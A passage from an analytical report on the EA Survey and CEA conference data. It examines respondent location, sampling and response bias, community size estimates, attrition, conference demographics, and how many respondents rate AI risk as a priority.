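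Ranking places by respondents per head exaggerates these effects. Rethink Priorities found that New Zealand ranked first in 2019, after its number of respondents doubled in a year when the overall sample shrank. Among cities with at least ten respondents, the English seaside town of Blackpool came third behind Oxford and Cambridge, probably because of the EA Hotel, a guesthouse there for people working on EA projects.

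*Number of EAs per capita by country*, a forum user's ranking based on the 2022 data, puts Estonia well ahead of every other country. One of Estonia's organisers attributed this to luck, a few active organisers early on and, half-jokingly, success in getting members to fill out the survey. In 2024, Estonia had 1.9% of respondents, or about 40 people. Germany had fewer than four times as many, though its population is about 60 times Estonia's.

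In the same discussion, Moss pointed out that a small country can enter or leave the top of the ranking depending on whether it has five respondents or none. But the forum user later compared 2022 with 2024 and found the order fairly stable among countries with enough respondents to appear in the published data, and Moss agreed that the rankings show some real consistency from year to year.

### Reading the location of AI safety jobs from the survey

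These figures describe where all respondents live, not where AI safety jobs are, and people who work on AI risk could live in very different places from the rest of the sample. If one respondent in ten worked on AI safety, all of them could live in London or the Bay Area, which together have 12.4% of the sample, and most respondents would still live outside the hubs.

In the 2019 survey, 24% of UK respondents had worked at an EA organisation, compared with 17% in the US and 7% outside the US and Europe. Many of these organisations work on causes other than AI safety, and the question leaves out AI companies and most universities.

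AI safety research papers are distributed across countries differently from survey respondents. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety papers by the country of their authors' institutions. The table compares the 2024 survey with the paper counts for 2019 to 2024 in ETO's *AI safety*.

| Country | EA Survey respondents, 2024 | AI safety papers | Most-cited AI safety papers |
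|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 21% | 30% |
| China | under 4% | 12% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Germany | 7.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Canada | 4.8% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 3.9% | 2% | 4% |

Some papers have no recorded country, which lowers every percentage in the last two columns, so comparing countries with each other is safer. China has nearly three times as many papers as the UK but, at most, about a quarter as many survey respondents. The US has almost five times as many papers as the UK but only two and a half times as many respondents. Someone who used the survey to locate safety research would overestimate the UK's share and almost entirely miss China.

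The paper counts have serious problems too. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine learning model selects the papers using a very broad definition of AI safety and sometimes includes irrelevant ones. The counts also leave out papers published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private. An earlier version, covering 2018 to 2023, gave the US 30% of about 45,000 papers, or roughly 13,500. The newer count has only 11,829 for a later period of the same length, even though the field was growing quickly, which suggests that the method or the underlying data changed. Many of the authors would probably not describe themselves as safety researchers either. China's large share is therefore good evidence that the survey misses a lot of relevant research, but it doesn't measure how many safety researchers work there.

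Job advertisements are a better starting point for working out where the jobs are. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of them and the AI company Anthropic posted 253, so these two employers account for about one in eight. A single large employer can therefore change a city's share of the jobs considerably, whether or not its staff have anything to do with effective altruism. Zurek sorted the postings by skill and type of employer, but a count by city would be more useful here. That count would still miss jobs that employers fill without advertising, and it would depend on which jobs 80,000 Hours, itself part of the EA movement, chooses to list.

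## Who answers the survey and who does not

Polling firms routinely correct samples that do not match the population. If women are half of a country's adults but only a third of the people who answered, the pollster gives each woman's answers more weight until women count for half of the total. This requires a census or similar record of the true share. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* could use this method for its April 2022 survey of 6,130 people because it studied the population of the United States, which has such records.

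There is no census of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for the 2020 survey also notes that many people do not respond, at rates that probably differ between groups, and that some parts of the community may never see the survey advertised. If analysts knew that one group was half as likely to answer as another, they could count each response from that group twice. They do not know this for any group, so Rethink Priorities sees little prospect of weighting the results to match the whole community.

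Even a known total would solve only part of the problem, because weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble those of the same kind who did not. If analysts knew the true share of women, they could correct the gender balance. But if women who work in AI safety were too busy to take the survey, the weighted sample would still contain too few of them.

Confidence intervals don't account for the error that arises when some groups answer at higher rates than others. In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men, with a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. If 40% of the men in the community answered but only 30% of everyone else did, the true share of men would be about 62%, well below the interval. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve the margin but would not reduce this error of more than six points if the response rates stayed in the same proportion.

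The team has considered other ways to draw a sample, and each has a serious drawback:

- **Screening the general public.** Among the 6,130 Americans in the 2022 survey, only about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and at most three seemed to have any real involvement. At that rate, finding 1,000 involved people would take at least two million interviews.
- **Sampling from a known list.** The earliest surveys included a random sample from the movement's main Facebook group, but the group's members no longer resemble the wider community.
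- **Recording who recruits whom.** Researchers who study hidden populations sometimes ask participants to recruit others, then give less weight to people with many connections. The team lacked the data to do this in 2020 and feared that recruitment through friends might skew the sample further.
- **Weighting to conference records.** If a conference were known to be 20% women but only 10% of its attendees in the survey were women, analysts could count those women roughly twice. They would then have to guess whether the same correction suits people who never go to conferences.

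### Estimating the size of the community

Nobody knows the community's make-up, but the team has tried to estimate its size. One early attempt used Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Of its 4,400 members, 843 (19%) took the 2018 survey. If the same share of all effective altruists took it, there would have been about 13,000 effective altruists. Moss rejected this reasoning because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the movement and may not identify with it.

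For the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities looked for groups whose members are more clearly part of the community and compared the number of respondents from each group with the group's size.

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at three EA organisations who answered a poll | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| EA Forum members | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Local group members | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |

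Many people belong to more than one of these groups, so the checks are not independent and their close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The staff poll also covered only 28 people. Even if they were a random sample of staff, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

The sizes of the other two groups are rough. The forum figure counts accounts that viewed at least one post in the six months before May 2020, and the forum may have grown between the survey and then. But some respondents may call themselves members without having visited in months. The local group figure adds up organisers' estimates of regular attendance, and the team suspects that organisers round up. In five of the largest local groups, the share who took the survey ranged from 31% to 50%.

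The team concluded from these checks that the survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged people (levels 4 and 5). The 2019 sample included 926 of them, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimated 2,315 in the whole community. A response rate of 50% would give about 1,850, and a rate of 30% would give nearly 3,100.

Less engaged people are harder to count because there is no comparable check for them. The team assumed that people at engagement level 3 were less likely to answer. The sample had about 733 of them. If 30% had answered, the community would have 2,443 people at level 3 and 4,758 at levels 3 to 5. If only 10% had answered, it would have 7,330 at level 3 and 9,645 at levels 3 to 5.

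A simulation that allowed the rates to vary estimated that there were about 6,500 active members (levels 3 to 5), with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000. The same report's main text gives the lower end as 4,500, probably because the simulation's results vary slightly between runs. The interval mostly reflects the team's assumptions about who answers. If the central estimate is right, the survey reached about a quarter of active members and roughly 18% of those at level 3.

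The estimate leaves out people at levels 1 and 2. The survey reaches only a tiny fraction of them, and many would not call themselves effective altruists anyway.

A footnote contains the most relevant figure for AI safety. In 2019, 202 respondents at level 5 said they currently worked for an EA-aligned organisation, which implies about 505 such people at a 40% response rate. That total covers every cause, and none of the three organisations in the staff poll was an AI safety organisation, so the response rate among safety staff could be quite different. Moss notes that some senior figures in the movement worry that their answers would identify them. If they skip the survey for that reason, it will be weakest on the people who run these organisations.

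The team later estimated that about 35% of highly engaged people answered the 2020 survey. The sample had 933 of them, which would mean about 2,670 in the community. That is 15% more than a year earlier, almost entirely because the team lowered the assumed response rate from 40% to 35%. The checks on these rates are too rough to establish a difference of five points.

### How far the results depend on the referrer

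Since the team cannot measure the bias directly, it tests how much the results vary across parts of the sample. In 2020 it compared respondents by how they had reached the survey. Men made up 59.4% of those who came through a link shared by other respondents and 82.6% of those who came through an email to people who had signed up at the previous survey. Allowing for the small size of these groups widened the range to between 55% and 86%.

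Rethink Priorities regards these bounds as much too wide. The true share of men could be 59.4% only if almost the whole community resembled the people who used the shared link, and those who came through other channels were a negligible part of it. But the link from 80,000 Hours alone brought in 465 people, 235 of them at level 3 or above, which is not negligible in a community of perhaps 4,700 to 13,000.

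The share of men remains uncertain even under a less extreme assumption. If the 2020 sample, which was 70.5% men, covered a quarter of the community and everyone else resembled one of the two extreme groups, the true share would be about 62% or 80%, depending on which group they resembled. Neither figure is likely, because nonrespondents also get their news of the movement through a mixture of channels, but the published interval of 68.3% to 72.8% is clearly too narrow to reflect this uncertainty.

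Race varied less by referrer. For most referrers, between 17% and 28% of respondents gave an answer other than White alone. The exception was an email to local group organisers, at 36%, probably because many groups operate in countries where most people are not White.

Changes in how respondents reach the survey can also create false trends. The EA Newsletter used to bring in more respondents than any other channel, but in 2022 the EA Forum brought in 29%, 80,000 Hours 21% and the shared link 12%. The ranking depends partly on timing, because people who follow several channels use whichever link they see first. If a tenth of the sample moved from the channel with the highest share of women in the 2020 test to the one with the lowest, the share of men would rise by 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.6 points it actually rose between 2022 and 2024.

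A cruder test is to exclude everyone who reached the survey through a particular referrer. When the team excluded respondents who had arrived through 80,000 Hours, the share who credited that charity with an important role in their involvement fell from 50.7% to 45%. The original 50.7% may be too high because the charity sends its own readers to the survey, but 45% is almost certainly too low because it leaves out many people the charity did influence.

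The 2020 analysis also treated how long people took to respond, and whether they agreed to take future surveys, as signs of reluctance. People who answer only at the last minute may resemble those who never answer, so a large difference between early and late respondents would be a warning of bias. All of these tests compare people who took the survey, so they cannot detect a safety researcher who follows none of the channels that advertise it, a serious limitation when the survey is used as evidence about AI safety.

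### What weighting by engagement would change

It is fairly clear that engaged people are more likely to answer, but the direction of the other biases is less clear. A worked example can only illustrate how much this could matter, because it applies the 2019 engagement figures to answers from 2024.

In 2024, 42.4% of highly engaged respondents said their main approach to doing good was working full-time on an impactful cause, compared with 11.7% of everyone else. In the 2019 sample, 44% of people at engagement levels 3 to 5 were at level 3. Weighting the 2024 percentages by the 2019 shares gives 28.8% overall, close to the 28.7% published for 2024. The table shows how that total changes if 40% of highly engaged people answer the survey but a smaller share of people at level 3 do.

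| Share of level 3 who answer | Estimated number at level 3 | Level 3 as share of levels 3 to 5 | Working full-time on an impactful cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no bias) | 1,833 | 44% | 29% |
| 30% | 2,443 | 51% | 27% |
| About 18% (total of 6,500) | 4,185 | 64% | 23% |
| 10% | 7,330 | 76% | 19% |

At the lowest rate, full-time workers' share of the community is a third smaller than it appears. Their number stays the same, but the community contains many more people who do something else.

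The groups from the two years do not match perfectly, because the 11.7% describes everyone at levels 1 to 3 in 2024, whereas the weights cover level 3 only. People at level 3 are probably somewhat more likely than the combined group to work full-time on a cause, so the true fall would be a little smaller. The example also assumes that people who did not answer resemble those at the same level who did.

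Other results are less sensitive to weighting. In 2024, research was the main career strategy of 22.1% of highly engaged respondents and 14.0% of the rest, so the most extreme weights would lower the overall share only from 18.5% to about 16%. They would raise the share earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, from 15% to between 18% and 19%.

Weighting for engagement would barely change the share of men. Rethink Priorities found in the 2020 data that men's odds of reporting a higher level of engagement were 1.25 times those of other respondents. If about 55% of respondents were highly engaged, the same extreme weights would lower the share of men from 70.5% to roughly 69%. The survey could still misstate the gender balance for other reasons, but the overrepresentation of engaged people is unlikely to explain why most respondents are men.

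Less engaged respondents tend to be older, so a survey that misses them will make the community look younger than it is. The size of this effect is harder to calculate.

### Why the number of respondents fell after 2022

The 2022 survey had 3,567 respondents and the 2024 survey had 2,078, a fall of 42%. The community losing two fifths of its members in two years would by itself explain the fall, but so would a drop in the response rate from, say, 40% to 23%.

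The 2022 survey was open for two months, from 31 October to 31 December, after the team extended the deadline (*Announcing EA Survey 2022*). Sleegers and Moss planned only about three weeks for the 2024 edition. Even with a short extension, people had much less time, and much of it fell in the holidays. The questionnaire's length cannot explain the difference, because the main part of each survey took about ten minutes.

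The survey's length probably explains some earlier changes in the number of respondents, which fell from 2,607 in 2018 to 2,166 in 2020. The advertised completion time was two to three times as long in 2019 as in 2018, and twice as long in 2020 as in 2018. Moss thought the extra length had put people off, and found that most referrers had brought in fewer respondents, including those that had promoted the survey as much as before. The team then made the 2022 survey much shorter, and the number of respondents rose by 65%.

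The 2024 sample is much smaller than the 2022 sample but only 4% smaller than the 2020 sample, so the size of the decline depends on the starting year. The published percentages also imply that about 55% of respondents in 2024, or more than 1,000 people, were highly engaged, compared with 933 in 2020. The number of highly engaged people in the community does not seem to have fallen below its 2020 level, unless they have become much more willing to answer the survey.

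Separate evidence suggests that some of the decline since 2022 was real. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a CEA post, engagement with CEA's programmes fell for two years in a row before growing by 20% to 25% in 2025. The summary does not give the size of the fall, so it cannot show how much of the 42% decline came from people leaving. Repeating the 2019 checks would be more informative. For example, if the share of active forum members who took the survey had fallen from 40% to about 23%, departures would explain little of the decline.

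### Following the same people across surveys

Like the totals, tracking individual respondents cannot separate people who left the community from people who stayed but did not answer again. Of the roughly 3,200 people the team could track from the 2022 survey, about 730, or 23%, reappeared in 2024. If 40% of the people still in the community answered in 2024, then 57% of the tracked respondents must have stayed. If only 23% answered, all the tracked respondents could have stayed.

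Some of the 2022 respondents missing from the 2024 survey had probably just tired of the questionnaire. Among 187 people who quit the 2022 survey before the question on politics, 97% did not reappear in 2024, compared with 76% of the others. Those who quit early may also have been less attached to the movement, so the difference does not cleanly separate survey fatigue from weaker attachment.

Earlier surveys show similar losses over shorter periods. Hurford reports in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that only 27% of people who gave an email address in 2017 gave the same one in 2018. Nearly three quarters of them probably had not left the community within about a year. Of those who gave an address in 2015, 16% reappeared in 2017 and 15% in 2018. If most of the missing people had been leaving steadily, the 2018 figure should have been noticeably lower. The pattern fits better with a small group of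 loyal respondents and a large group who take the survey once or change their email address.

Hurford compared three estimates of how many people remain involved after four or five years:

- **About 16%, from matching email addresses.** This counts everyone who changes address or skips a survey as having left.
- **About 60%, from comparing samples.** Hurford took the number of people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by a given year and divided it by the number who answered that year's survey. The result depends on both surveys reaching a similar share of the community.
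- **About 74%, from Giving What We Can.** In 2014, 5.8% of its members a year stopped donating or stopped replying. Over five years that compounds to a loss of about a quarter, but the calculation assumes that a single year's rate held throughout.

Hurford gave most weight to the 60% figure, though people who had joined early but missed the early surveys could inflate it. A reader pointed out that early members who skip the later survey would lower it, and Hurford accepted that the two effects might offset each other.

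Looking people up individually gives a clearer answer, at least for those with jobs. In a follow-up of people who had attended an online EA conference, an analyst checked 39 by hand and judged that only six had left their EA employer without taking another EA job. Most of the others had kept their jobs, found new ones in the movement or stayed involved in some other way. The same approach might work for AI safety staff, whose employers often list them publicly, but it would be hard to apply to thousands of survey respondents.

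Tracking respondents across surveys is better for comparing groups than for measuring how many people leave, provided that the groups are equally willing to take surveys. It cannot show why people left, or anything about those who left before the first survey. Average satisfaction with the community fell only slightly between 2020 and 2024, from 7.26 to 7.11 out of 10. Members could have become less happy without lowering the average further, because the unhappiest may have stopped answering.

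Rethink Priorities has tried to reach former members directly. *Help needed surveying non EAs* asked readers to pass a questionnaire to people who no longer had any significant involvement in effective altruism. The team had funding to recruit up to 200 people. It excluded those who had merely become less active, because they are much easier to find and would have filled most of the places.

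## Who attends the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences

CEA's conference records add to the EA Survey because they include people who never take it. About a third of the people at CEA's main conferences in 2022 were women or non-binary, about the same share as in that year's survey. About a third were people of colour, well above the survey's share. Attendees also tend to be younger than survey respondents. The published figures don't separate attendees who work on AI safety from the rest.

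EA Global is a series of large international conferences, held mostly in London and American cities. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) counts 24 of them since 2015, with over 18,000 attendees since 2018, a total that presumably counts people once for each event they attended. EAGx conferences are regional, and local organisers run them with CEA's support. According to CEA, they have broader admissions standards and reach about twice as many people. However, most of the demographic figures cover only EA Global.

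### From application to attendance

People who want to attend EA Global have to apply, get a place, register and travel, and some drop out at each step. The table shows how many applications CEA approved.

| Year | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 92% |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend online.

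Application reviewers look for an understanding of the movement's ideas and for plans to act on them professionally. They may turn down someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people, or who writes "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" and gives no details or relevant experience. People who work in ordinary jobs and donate part of their income are not the main audience. CEA has no target for how many attendees come from each cause. Since 2024 it has put less weight on knowledge of EA for applicants with long work experience, which should make attendees slightly older.

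At these approval rates, rejections alone can't change the make-up of a conference much. If a third of applicants in 2024 were women or non-binary, and CEA rejected them at twice the rate of men, they would still make up 30% of the people it accepted. Who applies matters far more, and CEA suspects that many people who would get in never apply, partly because they think the bar is higher than it is.

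Conference applications fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024, and the number of EA Survey respondents fell by almost exactly the same percentage. This is some evidence that the survey's decline reflects falling interest as well as a shorter deadline. But CEA also spent less on travel support and did little marketing in those years, and either could have reduced applications without anyone leaving the community.

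Travel costs affect who can come. CEA offered travel support to many attendees in 2022, then cut it after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of the movement. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations. Another 360 people missed that year's Bay Area or London event after CEA refused them travel support, though some may have had other reasons.

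A conference's location has a large effect on who attends. EAGxNigeria's organisers approved 443 applications for their 2025 event in Abuja, of which 325 came from Nigeria, nine from the United States and six from the United Kingdom. About 290 people attended. By contrast, EAGxVirtual (2024), held online, had registrations from 86 countries, 27 of which had only one registrant.

Many applicants also leave the demographic questions blank. At the 2025 Australasian conference, about a quarter of the 242 attendees did not state their gender, and a similar share did not state their pronouns. Hutton (2025), in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, combined the two questions and found that only 7.4% had answered neither.

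Hutton, who is non-binary, was not sure that merging the answers reflects people's identities accurately.

### Applicants, attendees and speakers in 2022

*Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* (Labenz, Li and Nathan, 2023) contains the most detailed public figures, which cover the 2022 conferences in London, San Francisco and Washington.

| EA Global 2022 | Women and non-binary people | People of colour |
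|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 35% | 38% |
| Registered attendees | 33% | 33% |
| Speakers and hosts | 43% | 28% |

"People of colour" here means everyone who is not White, plus White people who are Hispanic.

The share of people of colour fell by five percentage points between application and registration, so applicants of colour were about 20% less likely than other applicants to end up attending. If the whole difference arose at the approval stage, CEA would have accepted about 66% of applicants of colour and 82% of other applicants. For women and non-binary people, the equivalent gap from application to registration was about 9%.

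CEA did not know the reason for the gap. Its best guess was that applicants of colour were newer to the movement, which would count against them because reviewers look for familiarity with the movement's ideas. Reviewers did not see applicants' ethnicity, but they did see names and countries of residence, so bias is possible. Some of the gap may also have arisen after approval. One reader said that two attendees suspected travel costs had kept people away, and suggested comparing applicants from inside and outside the United States.

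The speaker figures mostly reflect whom CEA invited. Its staff approach people from underrepresented groups early and track the balance as invitations go out. Someone who appears in several sessions is counted once for each. Among speakers at talks, fireside chats and workshops, excluding the hosts who introduce them, 34.5% were women or non-binary, close to their share of attendees. The headline figure of 43% also includes hosts and people who led meetups. The share of people of colour was 27.3% and barely differs between the two counts.

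### How CEA's staff coded race

The 2022 application form had a free-text box for race or ethnicity. Assistants read each distinct answer and decided whether the person was a person of colour and which US census category fitted best. By this method, 67% of registered attendees were White, 24% Asian, 5% Hispanic only, 2% Black and 1% multiracial.

Li, who did most of the analysis, trusted the division into two groups more than the finer categories. Someone who wrote "Thai / Indian" is clearly a person of colour, but might have ticked either "Asian" or "multiracial" on a form. She suspected that this ambiguity was why the EA Survey finds many more multiracial people than CEA does. Speakers often gave no details, so she assigned them to one of the two groups based on what CEA knew about them.

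Several readers objected that "people of colour" is too broad a category. Nearly three quarters of the attendees in it were Asian, so a conference where 33% of attendees are people of colour can have very few Black attendees. "Asian" is also a broad label. It covers about three fifths of the world's people, and a Chinese American and a Chinese national may have little in common. Li replied that narrower categories would mean smaller samples and more coding errors.

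The racial and ethnic makeup of the regional conferences was quite different. Around 80% of people at EAGxSingapore were people of colour, about half of those at EAGxLatAm were Latin American or Hispanic, and most of those at EAGxIndia were Asian. Labenz and colleagues note that EAGx attendees often go on to attend EA Global, but they expected cuts to travel grants to weaken this effect in 2023. The 33% for 2022 may therefore be higher than the figures for later years.

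### Earlier figures, from 2019 to 2021

CEA began asking about demographics in its post-event feedback surveys in 2019. Swiss EA Data Science (SEADS), a group of analysts, studied the answers at CEA's request. Three events had usable data.

| Event | Mean age | Gave gender | Men | Women | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2019 | 27.4 | 345 | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| EA Global Virtual 2020 | 27.5 | 122 | 57% | 39% | 3% |
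| EAGx Virtual 2020 | 29.1 | 350 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

These figures come from people who filled in a feedback form, so they share some of the EA Survey's problems. The figure of 39% women at the first virtual conference is also based on only 122 people. Even if they were a random sample of attendees, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 48%.

SEADS report a standard error of 6.1 years for ages at the London conference. This must be a standard deviation, because a standard error that large in a sample of this size would mean that ages varied by more than a century. A standard deviation of 6.1 years suggests that most attendees were between their early twenties and early thirties. Their mean age was about three years below that of EA Survey respondents in the same year.

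CEA later released charts of registrations for its events over about 18 months in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the event, 32% to 40% of attendees were women or non-binary, 27% to 49% were not White, and 83% to 96% were aged 18 to 35. At least one of the events seems to have been for students, which probably explains the 96% figure. But even the lowest figures were slightly above those in the 2020 EA Survey, so a single unusual event can't explain the difference.

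### Why attendees differ from survey respondents

CEA posted these charts in a forum discussion of the EA Survey, where Rethink Priorities' survey team wondered in reply whether admissions or outreach had produced the difference. If so, applicants should resemble survey respondents more closely than attendees do. The team also noted that attendees were younger than survey respondents and more often students, and that students in the survey were slightly more likely to be female and slightly less likely to be White than other respondents.

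CEA answered that it did not use demographic quotas, and that applicants and attendees at its 2020 virtual events had been broadly similar. It explained the difference between attendees and survey respondents by saying that conferences appeal to people who have recently joined the movement and are planning their careers, while the survey probably gets more answers from people who have been involved for longer. The survey team was not convinced, because attendees did not seem "straightforwardly newer" than respondents. It thought age, student status and the general appeal of conferences were more likely explanations.

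The 2022 figures rule out admissions as the cause of the racial gap between attendees and EA Survey respondents. That year's survey was 78% White, so about 22% of its respondents were people of colour, compared with 38% of conference applicants and 33% of attendees. The gap was larger among applicants, and CEA's decisions, together with whatever happened between approval and registration, reduced it. Outreach before the application stage could still have contributed to the gap.

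Student status probably explains little of the racial gap. If students in the survey were five percentage points less White than other respondents, and a conference had 40 points more students than the survey, the conference would be only two points less White. The gap in 2022 was 11 points.

There is better evidence for newness, since recent cohorts in the EA Survey are less White than older ones. SEADS also found that White attendees at the 2020 virtual EA Global were significantly more likely than others to have been to an earlier conference, with no such difference by gender or age. However, the same result would appear if people of colour came once and did not return. At EA Global: Reconnect, a virtual event in 2021, 46% of those who answered said they had not engaged seriously with the movement before 2018, so more than half had been involved for at least three years.

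People of colour might also be less likely to take the EA Survey. The head of WANBAM, a mentoring programme for women, trans and non-binary people, raised this possibility after finding that 40% of its latest 120 mentees were people of colour. The survey team replied that a programme with diversity as part of its mission would attract a more diverse group. It added that among respondents from nearly every source that referred people to the survey, the share of people of colour was much lower than 40%. One badly worded invitation is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but people of colour could still be less willing to take the survey however they are invited.

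CEA's figures could also overstate the share of people of colour if White applicants were more likely to leave the race question blank. Blank answers would explain the whole gap in 2022 only if more than 40% of White attendees skipped the question and every attendee of colour answered it. A smaller imbalance could explain part of the gap.

The survey team could test this directly by comparing the race of 2022 respondents who had attended EA Global that year with CEA's records. If about a third of these respondents were people of colour, the conferences must attract a different part of the community. If the figure was closer to 22%, attendees of colour must be less likely to take the survey, and the survey would understate their share of the community. No such comparison has been found.

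The age gap is easier to explain, because a professional networking event attracts people at the start of their careers, and CEA does not aim its conferences at people who have settled into other work and donate. The gap has persisted as both groups have aged. Respondents to the feedback survey at EA Global Bay Area in February 2025 had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29, about two years below the figures in the 2024 EA Survey.

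### Events since 2023

CEA does not appear to have repeated its 2022 analysis for later conferences. The public figures cover single events or small parts of them. At EA Global in San Francisco in 2023, 47% of speakers and hosts were women or non-binary and 29% were people of colour, similar to the year before.

Of the people accepted to EAGxNYC, held in New York in August 2023, 51% used male pronouns, 31% female and 4% others, while 15% gave none. Depending on the gender of those 15%, about 35% to 50% of those accepted were not men. The organisers influenced this mix, because when fewer than 30% of early applicants gave pronouns other than "he/him", they tried to reach a wider range of people and gave some preference to underrepresented groups in admissions.

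Organisers have published less demographic data about larger and more recent conferences. EA Global's reflection on London 2025 reports 1,596 attendees, the most at any EA Global up to then, and 523 responses to the feedback survey, but no breakdown by gender, race or age. In *David Solar's quick takes*, Solar expected over 1,000 people in San Francisco in February 2026 and a new attendance record in London that May. There are no known demographic figures for those events either.

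The main gap for describing the AI safety workforce is the lack of any split by cause. AI attracts a lot of interest at these conferences. At EAGxNYC, interest in AI safety and governance so far exceeded interest in other causes that the organisers had to look for more AI speakers at short notice. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group, met staff from the UK's AI safety institute and the research organisation Epoch at EA Global London 2026. Timmerman (2025), in *Mapping the EA Community*, sorted the profiles of 650 people at EAGxAmsterdam by cause and location, but not by gender, race or age.

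Without such a split, the overall figures are consistent with very different descriptions of the people in AI safety. In 2022, the published share of attendees who were women or non-binary was 33%. If half of the attendees worked on AI, that share could have been 25% in the AI half and 41% in the other half, or the other way round.

EA Global Bay Area in February 2024, which CEA devoted to global catastrophic risks, was the closest event in the series to an AI safety conference. EA Global's review (2024) reports 820 attendees, some of whom complained that the event focused too much on AI compared with other risks. The review gives no demographic figures, but CEA asks applicants for their gender and race, so it could probably produce them for this event without a new survey.

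Even those figures would describe only safety researchers willing to attend an EA conference. About 90% of people who gave feedback thought they would probably have come to an ordinary EA Global anyway, but a couple of first-time attendees with at least 15 years of work experience said they came because of the focus on catastrophic risks. One reader asked whether CEA had considered an AI safety event without the EA name, which might attract far more people. CEA replied that it had looked into the idea but had not decided whether it was the right organisation to run such an event.

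## Respondents who prioritise AI risk

The share of EA Survey respondents who consider AI risk a top or near-top priority rose from under half in 2017 to about 70% in 2024. No published table breaks this group down by gender, age, race and education. The most useful figures are from 2018, when 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women rated AI risk the top priority. This implies that about 85% of the men and women who gave that rating were men. Later reports rely on regression models, which suggest that the gender gap has narrowed.

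### AI ratings from 2015 to 2024

AI risk was a divisive cause at first. About 16% of respondents to the early surveys thought it should receive no resources. By 2017 the share had fallen to about 6% (McCormick, 2017, *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*). The table shows how many respondents rated AI highly in the years with available figures.

| Survey | Rated AI the top priority | Rated AI top or near-top |
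|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16% | about 45% |
| 2018 | about 19% | 31% to 48% |
| 2019 | no figure | 44% to 49% |
| 2024 | 35% | about 70% |

Some of these numbers are estimates. The 45% for 2017 combines McCormick's separate figures for the San Francisco Bay Area and everywhere else, and the 19% for 2018 combines the rates for men and women. The ranges for 2018 and 2019 come from statements about several causes at once. These estimates are still precise enough to show that most of the increase happened after 2019.

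AI's average rating also rose relative to other causes. In 2020 it tied for second with research into which causes to prioritise, behind global poverty. In 2022 AI, global poverty and biosecurity were close together at the top, and in 2024 AI tied for first with global health and poverty. AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings rose between 2022 and 2024.

The increase in top ratings may be partly due to a change in the question. In 2018 and 2019, the highest option came with the instruction "Please choose one", which about one in six people ignored. The wording published for 2022 has no such instruction, so people may have given the top rating to more causes. The change matters less for the combined share of top and near-top ratings, because someone who obeyed the instruction and gave another cause the top rating could still rate AI near-top.

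Ratings can rise because existing members change their minds or because people with different views join. At least in the early years, many members changed their minds. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) compared the answers of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 moved AI into their top or near-top priorities and seven moved it out. The net gain of 29 was the largest for any cause. People who answer twice are probably more attached to the movement than average, so the shift may have been smaller among other members.

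Many respondents in the wider sample had also changed cause. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that 42% of 1,944 respondents had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Most of them had started with global poverty. Among those who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, AI risk was the most common top priority by 2019, though well under half chose it.

Highly engaged respondents rate AI higher, and Jamie E and Moss report that their share of the sample also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. This can explain only a little of the increase in AI's average rating. Even if highly engaged respondents rated AI one point higher than everyone else, an 11-percentage-point rise in their share would add 0.11 points to the average. AI ratings also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents, and the highly engaged share was still about 55% in 2024.

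### Published figures on who prioritises AI

In 2018, the survey team at Rethink Priorities reported that 47% of respondents who rated animal welfare a top or near-top priority were vegan and 27% were vegetarian. A similar profile of respondents who prioritise AI risk would be useful, and would need only their gender, age and race, which the survey collects.

In the same report's 2018 figures, global poverty was the most popular top priority among both men and women, but their next choices differed. AI was the top priority for 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women, and climate change for 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women.

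Donations showed a similar gap a year earlier. McCormick reports that, among donors, 10.9% of men and 1.6% of women gave to organisations focused on the far future. The survey listed only two such organisations, and the more popular was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. These figures may reflect familiarity with particular organisations as well as views on AI.

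In the discussion under McCormick's report, a member of the survey team noted that people in the Bay Area made up 3.7% of respondents in 2017 but 9.6% of those who rated AI the top priority.

Anyone could produce the missing table for 2017 and 2018 from the anonymised answers the team posted online, if the files are still available. Readers of *EA Survey 2018 Series* have reported that the link to the 2018 data is dead. No breakdown of AI ratings based on these files is known.

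### How a gap in ratings changes the make-up of a group

The make-up of the group that prioritises AI depends on the make-up of the whole sample and on how often each part of it gives AI a high rating. Suppose men are a share *p* of the sample, a fraction *a* of men rate AI top, and a fraction *b* of everyone else does. Then:

men's share of those who rate AI top = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

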